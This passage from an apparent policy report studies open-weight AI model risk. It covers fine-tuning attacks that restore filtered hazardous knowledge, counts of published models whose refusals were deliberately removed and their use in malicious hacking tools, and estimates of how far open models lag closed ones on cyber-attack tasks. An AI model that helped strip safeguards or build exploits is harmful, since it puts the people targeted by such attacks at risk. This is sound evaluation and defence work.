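Tampering with an open-weight model also directly tests what its users can do. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and defences, and measures both harmful answers and general ability after tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the training data and how long to train. A defence that survives a short test may therefore fail against someone who trains for longer.

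### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Developers can make dangerous capabilities harder to add through later training by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used an automatic filter to remove documents related to hazardous biology, and its strictest version removed about 8 percent of the main training collection. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

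O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 training steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Che and colleagues had recovered suppressed knowledge with at most 128 examples, so this resistance suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it suppressed.

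This resistance makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors, so longer runs would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing time. The public data and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of such material an attacker would need.

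A more immediate weakness of the filter is that the filtered models could still use the answer well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing it. An agent with a search tool could therefore recover some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such an agent would add little, because its user could run the same search. That may hold for an expert, but a novice may not know what to search for or how to interpret the result. An additional safeguard, circuit breaking, stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and access to the answer.

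The results come from multiple-choice tests of small models that weren't trained to follow instructions. The original question set is also flawed, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and added a version of the test that doesn't show the options together.

OpenAI found much less benefit from reducing biology data. It roughly halved the amount from several sources when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible because a model can still learn most of the facts from half as many documents, but not from almost none. The comparison is also a weak test because the two OpenAI models differ in other ways.

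Filtering may work less well for cyber skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but exploit development also draws on general programming, which developers want to keep. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern, since it kept most of its score on the company's cyber benchmark without the cyber-related data in its training. An evaluator should test the published model, and also test it with a search tool and after some training on exploits.

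Training can also transfer ability from one model to another. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) closed about 40 percent of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

### The modified models people have published

To learn what people do with open weights outside researchers' experiments, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The number of originals published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates removing safeguards appeared in late 2025.

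The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, reports a much higher count of 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The studies may differ mainly in how they treat copies, since the originals and copies 10a Labs counted add up to 11,635.

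10a Labs counted and classified these models but did not test what they could do. The label "uncensored" is also unreliable. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with only 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. An evaluator who downloads one to avoid refusals should therefore check whether it still refuses.

In controlled experiments, OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss without lowering its general scores, while FAR.AI's tests of Llama and Qwen models found almost no loss with one method and a substantial loss in answer quality with another. Amateurs have fewer resources for checking their work, so the average community model is probably no more capable than the original and may be somewhat worse. The average is a poor guide to the worst case, though, because attackers need only one good copy and can compare several before choosing.

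Most of the modified models are also far from the frontier. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a home graphics card, make up 41 percent of the collection. Convenience seems to matter more than ability when people build software with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. One model family accounts for 30 percent of the applications, mainly because a popular download service offers it by default.

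10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The hacking tools among them were ordinary programs built around existing uncensored models. Their makers had added prompts and tools but had not trained the models further. In this collection, people mostly removed refusals and built software around the result. Training to add dangerous skills may be rarer, or it may happen in private, where 10a Labs could not see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern.

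Removing a dangerous copy from one site would have a limited effect. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile of an account that published 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. If someone published a version with much greater skill in biology or hacking, evaluators would have to assume it would stay available.

### When a result needs a new test

How long a release-day result stays valid depends on what it measures. A result showing that a model can do something stays true of the published weights. If those of GLM-5.2 can write a particular exploit in 2026, they can still write it in 2030, although most users may have repaired the flaw by then. But a refusal rate stops describing the real risk as soon as someone publishes a working copy of the model without refusals.

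Even on the day of release, a model's failure to reach a danger threshold in testing is valid only for attackers with roughly the evaluator's methods and budget. In AISI's example, an agent gained about 5.4 percentage points each time its token budget doubled. At that rate, a score 20 points below a threshold would reach it in fewer than four doublings, so an attacker using about 13 times as many tokens could already cross it. A score far below the threshold will stay valid for longer than one just under it, but outsiders cannot calculate the margin if the developer keeps the threshold secret.

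A fixed retesting schedule, such as once a year, would suit the largest models poorly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so a yearly retest of GLM-5.2 would come long after many users had moved to its successor. Small models may need retesting for longer because people keep using them. 10a Labs describes two hacking tools that run on a modified version of Mixtral, a model from 2023.

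It makes more sense to retest when something happens that could change the result:

- Someone publishes a scaffold or prompting method that greatly improves a similar model on the same kind of task.
- A company or research group publishes a version with extensive further training in biology or cybersecurity, even for legitimate purposes.
- New training data or practice environments make it much cheaper to add a skill that the model lacked.
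- Evaluators discover a fault in the original test, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA.
- Investigators find that attackers have used the model for something it failed to do in testing.

Evaluators should test the new weights in the second case and run a new test on the original weights in the others. Testing every modified model would be impractical, so they could begin with widely copied versions of the strongest models and with any version whose maker claims better results in a dangerous field.

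Someone also has to be responsible for these tests. Wei and colleagues point to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions that others fine-tuned within a set computing limit. Without new legislation, outside evaluators can still prepare for retests by keeping the exact weights, settings and records from the first test. They can then change one thing at a time to tell whether a higher score comes from a better scaffold, a larger budget or new training.

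## Do the errors cancel when open and closed models are compared?

An evaluator who gives an open-weight model and a closed model the same tasks, tools and token budget makes some of the same errors with both. If these errors are equally large, they cancel in the comparison, although each model's score is still wrong.

Suppose a tight token budget halves each model's odds of solving a task. With a generous budget, the closed model would succeed 67 percent of the time (odds of 2 to 1) and the open model 50 percent (1 to 1). With the tight budget, they would succeed 50 and 33 percent of the time. The closed model's odds are twice the open model's in both cases, a gap of 120 points on the scale that CAISI uses. But the tight budget makes both models' scores 17 percentage points too low. If 50 percent were the danger threshold, the evaluator would wrongly place the open model below it.

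If the tight budget affected only the open model, the closed model would score 67 percent and the open model 33 percent, and the gap would double to 241 points. If it affected only the closed model, the two would tie.

An error on one side also changes the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open model matching it. Let *u*ₒ and *u*꜀ be the number of points by which an evaluator underestimates open and closed models, and let *g* be the number of points that the best closed models gain per month. Then

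error in the lag = (*u*ₒ − *u*꜀) / *g*,

where a positive result means that the published lag is too long. On the general capability index of Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's models rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, underestimating only the open models by two points would add two months to the lag.

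The errors also don't cancel if evaluators tested the older closed models with a different set-up. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose by 3 points between two rounds of testing in July 2026. Comparing its later score with a closed model's earlier one could make the open model's lag look shorter than it is.

### Published estimates of the lag

AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. Two other estimates come from Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cyber version of it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports another estimate, from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

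| Source | What it compared | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | Closed model with a similar success rate on 70 tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | Closed model that got about as far through the attack |
| AISI, internal tests | Open models from January to September 2025, cyber | 6–10 months | Earlier cyber evaluations, unpublished |
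| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months | Statistical model combining several benchmarks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch's cyber index |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber | No figure in months | Exploit benchmark and one simulated network |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months | Statistical model combining 15 benchmarks |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average | Epoch's general index |
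| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months | Curve fitted to METR's time horizons |
| Public–private analysis, May 2026 | Open models on 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months | Dates at which models first crossed score thresholds |
| Public–private analysis, May 2026 | Open models on 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Same method |

These estimates conflict on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Edwards and Emberson's average of four months is slightly longer than the three months Epoch found in October 2025, and the public–private analysis found that the gap had grown since early 2025. The lag may have changed differently for cyber skills than for general ability. But AISI has not published its 2025 tests, so outsiders can't check whether it used the same set-up in both years.

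The measured lag also depends on how an evaluator counts months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch's general index in April 2026. GPT-5 had reached almost exactly that level eight months earlier, but closed models did not clearly pass it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The lag is therefore eight months if counted from when closed models reached that level, and less than five if counted from when they clearly passed it. The wide margins of error on the index scores probably affect the lag less than they seem to. Most of the intervals extend much further up than down, which suggests that uncertainty about the scale itself would shift many models' scores together.

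Jumps at the frontier can lengthen the lag even while open models improve. Counting Barry's 6–7 months back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, around the time Opus 4.6 came out. AISI and CAISI had already matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.3 may still be better than GLM-5.2. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. An open model that is better than February's closed models but worse than April's may still be matched to those from February, and the later it is released, the longer its lag.

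AISI said it would test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot published the weights, but it seems not to have published such a test by early December 2026. The Decoder thought the preliminary results fitted the 4–7 month pattern, but those results can't confirm it because neither institute matched K3 to an earlier closed model.

Two milestones give a rough idea of K3's lag. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and K3 completed it once in July, about three months later. The second milestone comes from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 has now succeeded too. But a first success is weak evidence of reliability.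 In "The Last Ones", K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

### How far AISI's figures can be trusted

AISI's figure of four months rests on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. But the hardest level has only eight tasks, and reliably solving one more would raise a model's score there by 12.5 points, so a real difference on expert work could easily go unnoticed.

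AISI expects that its untuned set-up slightly underestimated the open models, but gives no figure for the error. It also ran the models through third-party hosts, which may have lowered their scores further.

A tight token budget seems not to have distorted the match between GLM-5.2 and closed models. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models, presumably because the open and closed models gained by similar amounts. This check would miss a small error, though, because strong closed models come out weeks or months apart. Opus 4.5 came out ten weeks before Opus 4.6, so a one-month error might not change which of them was the better match. The check also did not test how much GLM-5.2 would gain from a better scaffold.

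AISI treats the longer lag on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used few networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lags by more than seven months on this network, so AISI's headline range of 4–7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

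Knowing why GLM-5.2 stalled would help decide which figure to use. Early in the attack, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but AISI could not tell whether it later stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep planning. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models lies less in basic cybersecurity knowledge than in reliability and efficiency over long operations. If GLM-5.2 has the same weakness, it might be closer to four months behind for an attacker who does the planning, but would be nearly seven months behind for one who leaves it to work alone.

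"The Last Ones" also can't show how far ahead the best closed models are, because they have almost reached the end of it. GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a harder network that GPT-6 Astra solved. This limit doesn't affect the match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5, since neither was near the end of "The Last Ones", but it hides recent progress by closed models.

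### Errors that affect only one side

The table lists errors that can affect open and closed models differently, and whether each makes the published lag too long or too short.

| Source of error | Effect on the scores | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators leave closed models' filters on | Closed models score too low | Too short |
| Closed models refuse more because of their training | Closed models score too low | Too short |
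| Evaluators use scaffolds developed on closed models | Open models score too low | Too long |
| Token budgets are small and newer closed models need larger ones | Newer closed models score too low | Too short |
| Open developers train on more test material | Open models score too high | Too short |
| Hosts serve open models badly | Open models score too low | Too long |
| People improve open models after the test | The test misses later ability | Too long |

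CAISI avoided the first of these errors by switching off the closed models' filters. This gave the closed models no advantage, because GLM-5.2 has no such filters when people host it themselves. Trained refusals stayed active, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks CAISI checked. Any refusals therefore probably lowered mainly the closed models' scores, which made the measured lag slightly too short.

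For attackers who can use the closed models only with filters on, the lag may be zero on tasks that the filters block, because an open model may already be the best one available to them.

Nobody has measured all of these errors for the same pair of models, so adding them up would be guesswork. The largest difference in the published figures is between the lags measured on public and private benchmarks, which are about four months apart. The public figure is too short if extra training on test material caused part of this difference, and the private figure is too long if poor hosting did.

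### Why the published lag may be too long

The best argument that open models are closer to closed models than the estimates suggest is that an attacker would choose a scaffold that suits the model, find a host that serves it well, and perhaps train it further. AISI did none of this for GLM-5.2. Closed models may also have gaps in elicitation, but their developers can share advice and outsiders can't modify their weights.

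The lag between open and closed models would be shorter at equal spending on tasks where extra attempts help. AISI compared the models with the same token limits, but open models cost less per token. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at their developers' advertised prices. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.6, and about 45 times as many with V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5.

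Some newer results also show small gaps. The Russian press report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (the-geek.ru) describes two tests that the evaluation company Vals ran on simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's restricted cyber model, Daybreak, completed 81 percent. An attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6-Sol. According to the report, however, the models followed multi-step instructions. If those instructions laid out the attack, the models had to do much less of the planning that open models seem to struggle with.

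According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 on the public Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Vals ran with the same scaffold for every model. Opus 4.7 was only two months older. Mozilla's own estimate is harder to rely on, partly because Mozilla advocates for open models. In its fitted curves, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, which is a reason to doubt that the curves will hold for long.

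### Why the published lag may be too short

The counterargument is that most tests favour open models' strengths, because they use public or fairly short tasks, while serious attacks are long and unfamiliar. The estimated gap between open and closed models grows when tests are longer or less familiar, from four months on AISI's narrow tasks to nearly seven on its networks, and from 4–6 months on public benchmarks to 8–10 on private ones.

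In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets AISI's results this way. He thinks open models can look strong but sometimes lack proprietary models' ability to generalise. Clark has an interest in the comparison because Anthropic sells closed models. A weak scaffold could also produce the same pattern. But the exploit results fit his view too. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Better prompting might raise K3's total, but it would have to raise it a great deal to close that gap.

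The published figures are also for the best open model running on suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking, 10 points below the top score. The best one that fits on a single GPU scored 40, 23 points below the top score. Someone who can't rent a large model without being noticed is therefore further behind than the estimates suggest.

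The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because tighter export controls limit Chinese developers' access to computing and closed developers have made distillation harder. It puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on the same index, after a change of method. The nine-month figure is a technology news site's forecast, and even if it proves correct, it would not show that the estimates for GLM-5.2 were wrong. AISI's older *Frontier AI Trends Report* already gave a broad range of four to eight months for the general lag, based on outside data.

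The argument for a longer lag is the better supported of the two when a model works alone on a long, unfamiliar attack. The shorter estimates are more plausible when a skilled person steers the model, because that person can plan the attack and choose a suitable scaffold. Neither argument justifies replacing the published range with a single figure.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

An evaluator could learn most by retesting GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on the same new, private tasks:

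- Engineers would spend equal time designing a scaffold for each model. If GLM-5.2 gained more, the published lag would be too long.
- Half the tasks would come from a published set and half from an unpublished set of the same difficulty. If GLM-5.2 lost more ground to Opus 4.6 on the unpublished half, the public results would make the lag look too short.
- When GLM-5.2 stalled on a network, the evaluator would complete the next step for it in some runs and give it only a plan in others. Progress after receiving just a plan would point to weak planning. If it progressed only when someone completed the step, the more likely cause would be a lack of hacking skill.
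- The evaluator would run GLM-5.2 both on its own servers and through the hosts used in the first test, to measure how many points the hosts cost.

These experiments need to happen before Anthropic changes or withdraws Opus 4.6.

Evaluators could also measure the lag forward in time, by counting the months from GPT-6 Astra's release until an open model first solves Zero Energy. That would show how long defenders had between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Estimates made by looking back from today's open models cannot show this in advance.

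### Why an exact lag would not settle whether a model is dangerous

If closed models cross a danger threshold at time *t*, open models that lag by *L* months cross it at

*t* + *L*.

Even with an exact *L*, working out a date requires *t*, which depends on the actor and the harm and can't be found by comparing scores.

The same lag can therefore correspond to very different levels of danger. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes whose code was public but which had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind the closed frontier, but it could still do this task. Zero Energy, by contrast, was too hard even for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest closed models of July 2026. Help Net Security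 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later solved it with a median run of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168.

The threshold can also move while the lag stays the same. If users received Firefox updates as soon as the fixes became public, the exploits that GLM-5.3 built would work on far fewer computers, even though the model's capabilities and its lag would be unchanged.

The lag between open and closed models in cyber capabilities also can't be used to estimate the lag for biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, and none of the estimates in the table measures how much an open model helps someone with dangerous laboratory work.
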